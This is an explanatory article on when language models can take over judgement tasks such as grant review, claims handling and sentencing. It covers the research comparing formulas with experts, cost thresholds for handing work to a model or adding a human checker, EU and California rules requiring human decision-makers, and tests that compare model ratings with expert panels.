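# When language models become good enough for tasks that need human judgement, and how to tell

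## What judgement tasks are and how machines have taken them over before

A judgement task has no agreed procedure that settles the answer, so someone has to weigh considerations against each other. Examples include diagnosing an illness from unclear symptoms, grading essays, sentencing offenders and reviewing research papers. Organisations have mostly left such work to people with training and experience. In the 2020s, large language models ("models" from here on) such as ChatGPT and Claude became another option. They learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in language. People can test whether a model does a particular judgement task well enough to take it over, and the answer differs from task to task.

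A foundation officer has two grant applications and money for one. One proposes a cheap change that would probably improve a malaria test, and the other proposes a risky attempt at a new vaccine. There is no rule for ranking them, so the officer reads both, considers the applicants' records, the odds of success and the value of success, and picks one. A model can read the same two documents and choose one in seconds. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, could also look up the applicants' earlier papers and check the budget.

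It is hard to tell whether the pick is any good. An arithmetic problem has a ground truth, an answer that people know to be correct and can score other answers against. Researchers can therefore build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. For the two grants, it is unclear what the ground truth would be, or whether there is one.

### How anyone could know the right answer

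Part of the officer's decision is a forecast of whether the vaccine project will produce a vaccine. Forecasts, like many diagnoses, can be scored by comparing them with what happened, such as an election result or a biopsy result. This is simple in principle, but in practice the wait may be ten years, and the officer only learns how the funded project went. The rejected project has no outcome unless somebody else funds it.

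The outcome can't settle whether the vaccine proposal is well designed, because good designs sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed by luck. The best standard is the opinion of qualified reviewers, who only partly agree with each other. Essay grading and peer review depend entirely on this kind of standard. A model's score on such a task is its agreement with experts, and the experts' disagreement with each other limits how high that score can go. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling.

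Even if everyone agreed about the odds and the designs, the officer would still have to decide whether a small chance of a vaccine is worth more than a near-certain better test. That depends on whether the foundation's values count, or its donors', or the patients'. Much of sentencing and company strategy depends on the same kind of choice, and more data will not settle it. An outsider can still check whether a decision follows from values stated by someone with the authority to set them.

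Most real tasks combine prediction with value judgement. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, open with the example of parole in Pennsylvania, where a state board considers offenders with maximum terms of two years or longer once they have completed half the maximum. Whether a released prisoner offends again can be observed later. How much risk the public should bear for an earlier release is a question of values that even a perfect forecast would not settle.

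### Formulas against experts

Mechanical procedures began to match experts at some judgement tasks long before computers could process text. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

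In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 comparisons of what he called clinical and statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person considers the information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, which later writers also call mechanical, an equation or table turns the information into a prediction by a fixed rule. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinical one in every comparison but one, and a later correction turned that apparent win for the clinicians into a tie.

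People often started these comparisons with an advantage. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted incoming students' grades after reading a long file on each student and holding an interview. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record, both of which the counsellors also had. It did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Wittman's 1941 scale predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, and Wittman set the weights by judgement from earlier studies. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and for 85% of the 139 who did not improve, against 49%. Its information came largely from clinicians, and it replaced the step in which they combine that information into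 a prediction.

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the later research in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical predictions of human health and behaviour were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical ones, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. In the simplest count, given by Grove and Meehl, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of 136 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have extra information. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well the clinicians did. The 8 studies that favoured clinicians did not share a field or a type of clinician, so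 they do not point to a speciality in which people reliably predict better.

Nearly half the studies were draws, so "formulas beat experts" is still a little too strong as a summary. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in those cases because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding through a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a fair reason to use the formula, but it doesn't account for how each method's mistakes affect the people concerned.

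The formulas did not even have to be good ones. An ordinary linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each variable by a weight and adding up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that "improper" models, with weights set by intuition or all set equal, also outperform clinical intuition at predicting one number from others. This is partly because useful predictors tend to overlap, so quite different weights rank the cases in much the same order as long as each has the right sign. One of Dawes's models predicted marital happiness from how often a couple made love and how often they fought.

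Harford (2026) points out in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that choosing a formula's variables takes some expertise. Dawes could have tried to predict marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria, but he knew it was irrelevant. The formulas still relied on people's knowledge of which facts matter, but replaced their case-by-case weighing of those facts.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override an equation. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should no longer follow the equation. Many clinicians took this example as permission to override equations in their own work, because their patients also have special circumstances that no table covers.

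Grove and Meehl reply that the clinician and the formula are right or wrong together whenever they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where the clinician overrules the formula. If the overrulings were right more often than not, clinicians would be more accurate overall. They aren't, so Grove and Meehl conclude that the overrulings tend to be wrong. A parole officer who senses that a prisoner has changed for the better has weaker grounds for overruling the formula than someone predicting whether a person in a hip cast will go to the cinema, because the change is harder to see and its effect on behaviour is less certain.

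As Grove and Meehl point out, this conclusion is too quick, because clinicians also depart from the formula when they have noticed nothing special and are just weighing the same facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no predictions, so that exactly one of them is right each time. In 40 of these, the clinician has spotted what looks like a special fact, such as a broken leg, and is right in 30. The other 160 disagreements come from mere inconsistency, and the clinician is right in 60. The formula is right in 110 cases and the clinician in 90, so a researcher would conclude that the formula did better, even though the clinician was usually right in the broken-leg cases. Following the formula in all but those 40 cases would give 130 right answers, more than either gets alone. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two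 kinds of disagreement. They provisionally advised overruling a formula only for something as clear-cut as a leg in a cast.

### How far experts differ on the same case

Professionals disagree with each other more than most of them expect. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same five fictional customers. Two underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of the underwriters and executives had predicted. In another study, 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for 16 fictional cases, and they all recommended prison in only three. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15. Two psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness about half the time.

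Some of this spread comes from lasting differences between people, such as one judge being harsher than another, and some comes from changes in one person's mood or tiredness from day to day. Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the right answer. If two underwriters quote very different premiums for the same customer, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know which. A formula always gives the same output for the same facts, though it can be consistently wrong.

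Expert intuition can still be worth trusting. In 2009 Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting its failures, wrote a paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person has had the practice and feedback to learn those cues. Kahneman later gave diagnosticians as an example of people who work in a regular enough environment, and stock pickers as an example of people who don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman rated candidates for officer training, learned that his ratings barely beat guesswork, and felt just as certain about the next batch.

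By these standards the foundation officer is badly placed. Results take years, and the rejected applicants never report back.

### What changes when a model reads the case

Before a formula can be applied to a grant application, somebody has to choose which features count and code each one as a number. Grove and Meehl thought written material was no obstacle in principle, since a clerk can code anything in a document. For instance, a clerk could count the adjectives in the notes on a juvenile delinquent that mean something like "aggressive". They granted that coding loses some of the flavour of a case, but doubted that the lost part helped anyone predict. They considered it a "science fiction idea" that a computer might analyse a patient's talk moment by moment and signal to the therapist, but thought it would be foolish to reject the idea out of hand.

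A language model works from the text of the case, so nobody has to pick or code variables. It will also attempt a one-off decision for which no table of past cases exists. This removes the old practical complaint that most practitioners had no equation for the task in front of them. A model may also catch a broken-leg exception if the file mentions one, such as the lead scientist's retirement next spring, noted on page 30. Machines can therefore attempt a much wider range of judgement tasks than they could in Meehl's time.

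However, seventy years of studies of formulas cannot show how good a language model's judgement is. Part of a formula's advantage was that it always gave the same answer to the same inputs, while a model can change its answer when someone rewords the request or just asks again. The better formulas also took their weights from past outcomes of the same task. Developers train a model on text of every kind, and quite possibly nobody has compared its picks with how funded grants turned out. Grove and Meehl gave a similar warning about the software of their day, which could print an interpretation by a fixed procedure without that interpretation being a statistical prediction. A model that weighs an application in prose has something in common with both the clinician and the equation.

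### The view that judgement cannot be computed

Some writers think that machines do not take over judgement itself, however well they predict. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that certain work, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, should stay with people even if a computer could do it. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith separates reckoning, which computers do very well, from judgement, which in his account requires a commitment to getting the world right and responsibility for what follows. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb define judgement more narrowly in *Prediction Machines* (2018), as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They define prediction as filling in missing information, and argue that as machines make it cheaper, human judgement becomes more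 valuable.

Blair Effron, who advises companies on deals, made a business version of this argument in January 2026 in *AI may transform business, but human judgment still guides decisions*. He defines judgement as the capacity to arbitrate among competing values when "the right answer is not waiting to be computed". He calls it uniquely human and doubts that anyone will automate it soon. In one of his two examples, an AI-assisted analysis recommended selling a company's slow-growing unit, while by his account judgement favoured selling the volatile one. He concedes that it is too early to know which was right. In the other, a model suggested an acquisition price that he thought was low because the two chief executives had a fraught relationship. The seller rejected that price and later accepted a higher one.

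This is weak evidence. The cases were remembered and picked by the person whose judgement they support. Grove and Meehl quote Jevons on this habit: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". The first case also has no outcome yet. The second looks like a broken-leg case, because the advisers knew something about two people and Effron does not report whether anyone had told the model. The seller's acceptance shows only that the price was high enough for the seller, not that it was a good price for the buyer.

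Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) make a better argument in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*. They imagine a student who uses AI to write a vaccination plan that is well structured, grounded in global evidence and wrong, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust. Someone could have typed those facts in, but only after realising that they mattered, and for Turekian and colleagues, judgement consists of that realisation. Dawes's formulas also left this part to people, who chose the variables. The student is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show whether a current model would ask about refrigeration before recommending a vaccine, but one can test this.

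The formula studies suggest a reply to most of this. Practitioners had long told Grove and Meehl that statistics do not apply because each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl replied that nobody would accept that answer from a doctor when asking how often an operation succeeds. Burgess's count of 21 facts involved no commitment to the world in Smith's sense and no responsibility, yet it picked out future parole violators better than three psychiatrists did. Smith may be right about what judgement is, but a machine without it may still give more accurate answers. People's conviction that a task needs judgement has been poor evidence that they do it better than machines.

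However, the studies behind this reply only compared predictions with outcomes. They don't settle the officer's remaining question, whether a small chance of a vaccine is worth more than a near-certain better test. They also don't refute Weizenbaum's objection, which never depended on machines performing badly. A model will answer the officer's question if asked, but unless the foundation has told it how to weigh certainty against ambition, the answer will depend on a weighting that nobody at the foundation chose.

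## What counts as good enough

Even after someone has settled what counts as a mistake, a model can be good enough for one use and not for another, depending on the consequences of its mistakes and who would otherwise do the work. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $52 to decide each claim and could have a model do it for $2. The handler gets 5% of claims wrong and the model 8%. Using the model would save the insurer $50 per claim but add an average of three wrong decisions per 100 claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the claims.

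### The cost rule

Let c be the person's cost per case and h the share of cases the person gets wrong. Let m and e be the same two numbers for the model, and let L be the average loss from one error. The expected cost of a case is then:

person: c + hL

model: m + eL

Hand-over means letting the model's answer stand without a person redoing or checking it. It pays when m + eL is less than c + hL, which rearranges to:

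e < h + (c − m)/L

The right-hand side is the threshold, the error rate below which handing the task to the model is better than leaving it with the person. It equals the person's error rate plus the increase in errors that the saving would offset.

The insurer saves $50 a claim. If an error costs $1,000, as it might with lost luggage, the threshold is 5% + 50/1,000, or 10%. If an error costs $50,000, as it might with a house fire, the threshold is 5% + 50/50,000, or 5.1%. The model with the 8% error rate is good enough for luggage but not for fires, so the insurer can't decide whether to use it from the accuracy figure alone. If an error costs only $100, the model could get more than half the claims wrong and still save money. The more an error costs, the closer the threshold gets to the person's error rate.

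The rule assumes that every error costs the same, which may be unfair to one side. A handler might mostly misjudge borderline claims, while the model occasionally approves an obvious fraud. If the model's average luggage error costs $1,500 and the handler's costs $1,000, the model costs $122 a claim and the handler $102, so handing claims over to the model no longer saves money. Very rare errors that cause enormous losses are even harder to average. The insurer also has to estimate e and h from the same kind of claims. The foundation officer choosing between two grants can't make those estimates, because nobody knows how often officers pick the wrong one.

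### Adding a checker

The obvious compromise is to let the model decide and have a person check. Suppose the checker costs v per case and catches a share d of the model's errors. The expected cost becomes:

m + v + (1 − d)eL

For the insurer, with a checker who costs $30 a claim and corrects every error that he or she catches, the expected costs per claim are:

| Who decides | An error costs $1,000 | An error costs $50,000 |
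| --- | --- | --- |
| Handler | $102 | $2,552 |
| Model, unchecked | $82 | $4,002 |
| Model, checker catches half the errors | $72 | $2,032 |
| Model, checker catches a quarter of the errors | $92 | $3,032 |

Checking is better than using the model alone only if its cost, v, is less than deL, the loss the checker prevents. On luggage claims, a checker who catches a quarter of the errors costs $30 and prevents $20 of losses, so the insurer should not use one. The model with a checker loses its whole advantage over the handler once v reaches (c − m) + L(h − (1 − d)e). For a checker who catches half the errors, that limit is $60 on a luggage claim and $550 on a fire claim. For one who catches a quarter, the limit on a fire claim is below zero, so the insurer should stay with the handler even if the checker works for free. As the stakes rise, the share of errors the checker catches becomes more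 important than what the checker costs.

Checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. To know whether the model was right to refuse a claim, the checker may have to read the whole file, which brings v close to the $52 that the handler cost. The saving is then gone, and the only remaining reason to use the model is that it and the checker together make fewer mistakes than the handler alone.

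Adding a human checker may not reduce errors, because real checkers sometimes overturn right answers. If a model gets 8 of 100 claims wrong, and a checker fixes 4 of those but wrongly overturns 5% of the 92 right ones, 8.6 errors remain on average, more than before the check. The risk is real, since Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians who overrule a formula tend to be wrong.

### Checking cost as the limit on automation

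Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking will limit automation more than the ability of models will. In their theory the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and on how long the world takes to show whether a decision was right. They sort work by these two costs:

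| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

This fits the early history of the technology. Chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds, became popular first. The foundation officer's choice between two grants belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone because a model can rank the grants for almost no money, but nobody can check the ranking for years.

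Catalini and colleagues expect firms to give models work that the firms can't check, because the firm keeps the saving while many of the errors harm other people. Suppose that wrongly refusing a fire claim costs the family $50,000 but costs the insurer only $1,000 in complaints. Under the cost rule, the insurer's threshold is 10%, so it hands over to the model with the 8% error rate. Counting the family's loss as well would lower the threshold to 5.1%, and the model would not qualify. One remedy that Catalini and colleagues propose is liability law that makes the firm pay for such losses.

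They also expect good checkers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which are the parts firms automate first. Senior staff also write down what they know, and this becomes training data for their replacements. Using a second model as the checker is cheap, but both models may miss the same errors. A second model that catches half of the errors people make could catch a far smaller share of the first model's errors.

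All of this is theory, and the paper's main result depends heavily on the assumption that human checking can't get much cheaper. Checking often can get cheaper for high-volume work, because nobody has to check every case. If the insurer pays experts $30 per decision to review 1,000 of the model's decisions, it spends $30,000 once, or 30 cents a claim over 100,000 claims. That is enough to estimate e, provided that later claims resemble the reviewed ones and the experts can recognise a wrong decision. Checking cost is a much harder limit for one-off decisions, and for those where even experts can't tell whether the model was wrong.

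### Good enough compared with whom

The c and h in the rule belong to whoever would do the work if the model didn't, and people have different alternatives in mind. Suppose a family has to decide whether to accept the insurer's offer after a fire, and a wrong decision costs $50,000. The costs and error rates below are invented, with the model again at $2:

| The family's alternative | Cost | Error rate | Threshold for the model |
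| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best insurance lawyer in the country | $500 | 1% | 2.0% |
| An average insurance lawyer | $52 | 5% | 5.1% |
| The adviser who is free this week | $40 | 12% | 12.1% |
| Nobody | $0 | 40% | 40.0% |

A model that is wrong 8% of the time fails against either lawyer and is a clear improvement on the other two alternatives.

Sceptics often compare models with the best experts. Effron's example of the acquisition price compares a model with some of the best-informed people in the business. That comparison is right for a company that can hire them, but matching them is an odd general requirement, since most human practitioners would fail it too.

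*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that an AI judge needs to be only as fair as human judges, not perfectly fair. The studies of formulas and clinicians used much the same standard, comparison with ordinary practice. This standard suits a court system or hospital chain choosing a policy for thousands of cases. However, a model that matches the average lawyer overall may still be much worse on one kind of claim.

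Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, proposed the "best available human" standard in a 2023 essay. A model meets it if it does better than the best person who can actually help at that place and time, so the same model can be good enough in a village clinic at night but not in a teaching hospital during the day.

For many people, the alternative to a model is no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Even a mediocre model can be good enough when the alternative is no help. But confident, wrong advice may lead someone to sign away a good claim when they might have been cautious without it, so the model's errors could do more harm than the errors people make alone.

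Under the cost rule, a model should be compared with what would really have happened without it, which for most people means the available adviser or nobody. But whoever runs the service partly decides who is available. A hospital that gives its night cases to a model because it has no night specialist has less reason to hire one. If Catalini and colleagues are right about junior staff, the available advisers will also become less capable over time, and the model will come to look good enough without having improved.

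### When the law requires a person

The law may still bar a model from deciding alone, even if it is well below every one of these thresholds. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even where a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can demand that a human step in.

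The European Commission has proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the proposal, describes the current rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left the change out.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. It does not generally require a person to make each decision. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027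 for stand-alone systems with these uses. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

California went further for decisions to discipline or fire workers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must get written notice, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors,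 according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

Newsom signed related limits on AI in professional work. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another measure stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

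None of these rules has an exception for a model that outperforms people. There is a case for this even in terms of cost, though it looks wasteful if the only aim is to minimise errors. A worker whom a machine wrongly fires loses far more than the employer does, so an employer that weighs only its own losses will check too little. SB 947 makes the employer pay for a checker but sets no minimum for how many errors the checker has to catch. A manager who corroborates nearly every decision adds cost with little benefit.

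### Whether people accept machine decisions as fair

One reason to require a human decision-maker is that people may consider a machine's decision unfair even when it is right. Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with American participants. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story in which a man named John Smith was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

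On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing added 0.30 points and an understandable decision added 0.31. In the second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing added 0.29 and an understandable decision added 0.30. A hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human judge. Participants rated an algorithm with both improvements about as fair as a human judge with neither, but the gap remains where human judges already hold hearings and explain their decisions.

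Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human. They estimated that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness 27%, the belief that it understood John less well 12%, and the feeling that he had less of a voice only 2%. If that is right, much of the gap could close as people see evidence that machines decide accurately. But the estimate depends on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test, and it leaves almost 30% of the gap unexplained.

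They report that the gap was no larger for sentencing than for the camera refund, which would be surprising, but the experiment can't show whether people mind more when prison is at stake. Their point estimates rise from 0.35 for the refund to 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The participants were also reading about a stranger's case, two years before ChatGPT, and the algorithm in the story did not converse with anyone. The preference for humans isn't universal. In a 2020 study of university admissions by Marcinkowski and colleagues, people preferred the automated decision.

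Some legal philosophers would say that ratings measure the wrong thing. Lon Fuller held that adjudication is special because the person affected takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On that view, a hearing before a machine that can't respond to reasons is a sham, however fair it feels. Whether a machine responds to reasons is harder to judge for a language model than for the algorithms Fuller's followers had in mind, because a language model can at least answer a litigant's arguments.

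The cost rule can also include perceived unfairness directly. If people resent machine decisions enough to appeal more often or ignore them, that adds a cost u to every case, and the threshold becomes h + (c − m − u)/L. If extra appeals cost the insurer $30 a claim, the luggage threshold drops from 10% to 7%, and the 8% model fails there too. Earlier research links perceived fairness to obeying the law, but Chen and colleagues measured ratings, not behaviour. The insurer would therefore have to estimate its own u by trying the model on some claims and counting the appeals.

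## How to test a model against human experts

The cost rule requires error rates, but essays and grant applications have no answer key to count errors against. Testers have to compare the model's answers with those of experts who disagree with each other, so they need to know how much agreement to expect.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 grant applications, mark each one "fund" or "decline", and give the same answer on 70. On the other 30, a model can match only one of them. The highest average agreement a model can reach with the two reviewers is therefore 85%, which is called the noise ceiling. A model that scores 75% agrees with the reviewers more often than they agree with each other, even though its score looks like a 25% error rate.

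For numerical ratings, testers usually report a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The ceiling then depends on the reliability R of the panel's average rating, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two equally large panels. By a standard result of test theory, which *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies to ratings of images, a judge who always knew the true score would correlate with the panel's average at √R. If the ratings of two single people correlate at r, a panel of k people has a reliability of:

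R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) has an extreme example. People rated how safe the places in images looked, and the estimated correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.138. The table gives the resulting ceiling, and the correlation one more person would be expected to reach with the same panel:

| Ratings averaged per image | Noise ceiling | One more person |
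| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The last column is lower because one person's rating is noisy too, so the expected correlation is √(R × r). The model in the study reached a correlation of 0.26 on images with 7.4 ratings on average, about 35% of the ceiling. By the same formula, one more person would have reached about 0.27, so the model was roughly as good as a typical rater and far worse than an ideal one. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also separates these two standards. A tester who would otherwise hire one rater should compare the model with a typical rater, and one who would hire a whole panel needs a higher standard.

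### Why a score alone doesn't settle it

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer, rewards guessing the common answer. If reviewers decline 90 of 100 applications, a program that declines everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time by chance, so its kappa is 0. Another common measure, F1, combines the share of the model's picks that the reviewers also picked with the share of the reviewers' picks that the model also picked. The program picks nothing, so its F1 for "fund" is also 0.

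Measures of agreement such as F1 and kappa don't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no established criterion determines whether an F1 of 0.6 is sufficient. The score that people would get also differs from task to task. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts marked which criteria on a list each answer met, across 101 tasks. The kappa between the experts was 0.589, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the two of them. Without the experts' figure for comparison, the model's kappa would look mediocre. On F1, the experts agreed slightly more with each other (0.813) than the model did with them (0.802).

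*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) compared six models with people on ten tasks. One task was to judge whether the name of a variable in a program fits its value. Agreement between people was 0.52 on average, and agreement between people and models was 0.49. A tester with these numbers still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and whether people might have agreed more with the models than with each other on a different sample of cases.

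### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned those two decisions into a procedure. Three or more people and the model independently answer the same cases. The tester then sets aside one person, reviewer A, and scores A and the model on each case by the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. For numerical ratings, the score depends on how far A's and the model's ratings are from those of the remaining people.

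Ties are common when three reviewers, A, B and C, choose between "fund" and "decline". A and the model tie whenever they give the same answer. They also tie when B and C disagree, because either answer then matches exactly one of them.

The tester next computes two advantage probabilities. The model's is the share of cases in which it scored at least as well as A, and A's is the share in which A scored at least as well as the model. Suppose A does better on 18 of 100 applications, the model does better on 14, and they tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage probability is 0.82 and A's is 0.86.

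A is ahead by 0.04, but A also costs more than the model. The test therefore subtracts a penalty, ε, from A's advantage probability. A paired t-test then checks whether A's lead is smaller than ε by more than chance would explain:

t = (0.04 − ε) / 0.0567

The 0.0567 is the standard error of the lead. Each case scores +1 if A did better, −1 if the model did and 0 for a tie. The tester divides the standard deviation of these scores, 0.567, by the square root of 100. The model wins a single comparison if t is below about −1.66. With ε = 0.1, t is about −1.1 and the model doesn't win. With the same answers but ε = 0.2, t is about −2.8 and the model wins clearly.

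The tester repeats this with B and then C set aside. Each comparison gives the model another chance to win by luck, so the tester corrects for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are several comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, here two out of three. If the comparisons with B and C came out like the one with A, the model would win all three with ε = 0.2 and none with ε = 0.1.

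### Who sets the penalty

The result can therefore depend on the tester's choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They accept any other value the tester can justify. When they varied ε for four models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset with ε above 0.3, and the models failed on all but one dataset with ε below 0.05.

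The penalty ε plays a similar role to (c − m)/L in the cost rule, but (c − m)/L shrinks as errors become more expensive. The suggested values of ε are most lenient for expert work because experts cost the most, but mistakes in expert work are often expensive too. An insurer should use a far smaller ε for fire claims than for lost luggage, even if the same experts handle both. Calderon and colleagues list the cost of mistakes as a factor in choosing ε, but their rule of thumb leaves it out.

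### Results so far

The t-test needs at least 30 cases. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 were usually enough with ε = 0.2, and 100 to 150 with ε = 0.1. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

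A model could pass on a whole task but fail on parts of it. In a dataset of skin lesion images, every model passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but the models struggled with shape, such as asymmetry or an irregular border. In another dataset, people rated summaries for consistency and gave the top score 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral gave similarly lopsided ratings and got an advantage probability of 0.87, against about 0.45 for the other models. Across all the summary ratings, its correlation with people was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

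Researchers have since used the test on new tasks. For *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students rated answers on sets of 74 and 72 questions, and the model won every comparison. The test couldn't work for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) because each of the 288 raters rated only 10 pairs, far too few for a separate t-test on each person.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed this obstacle with a version that doesn't require the same people to answer every case. It draws three human answers for each case and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It then replaces one of the three answers with the model's and measures agreement again. After many repetitions on resampled cases, the model passes if the test can rule out that it increases disagreement by more than 10%. This margin is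 stricter when people agree more. If they agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04. If they agree at 0.90, it may fall by at most 0.01.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On that dataset, people agreed with each other at 0.90, and including the best model's answers lowered agreement to 0.61.

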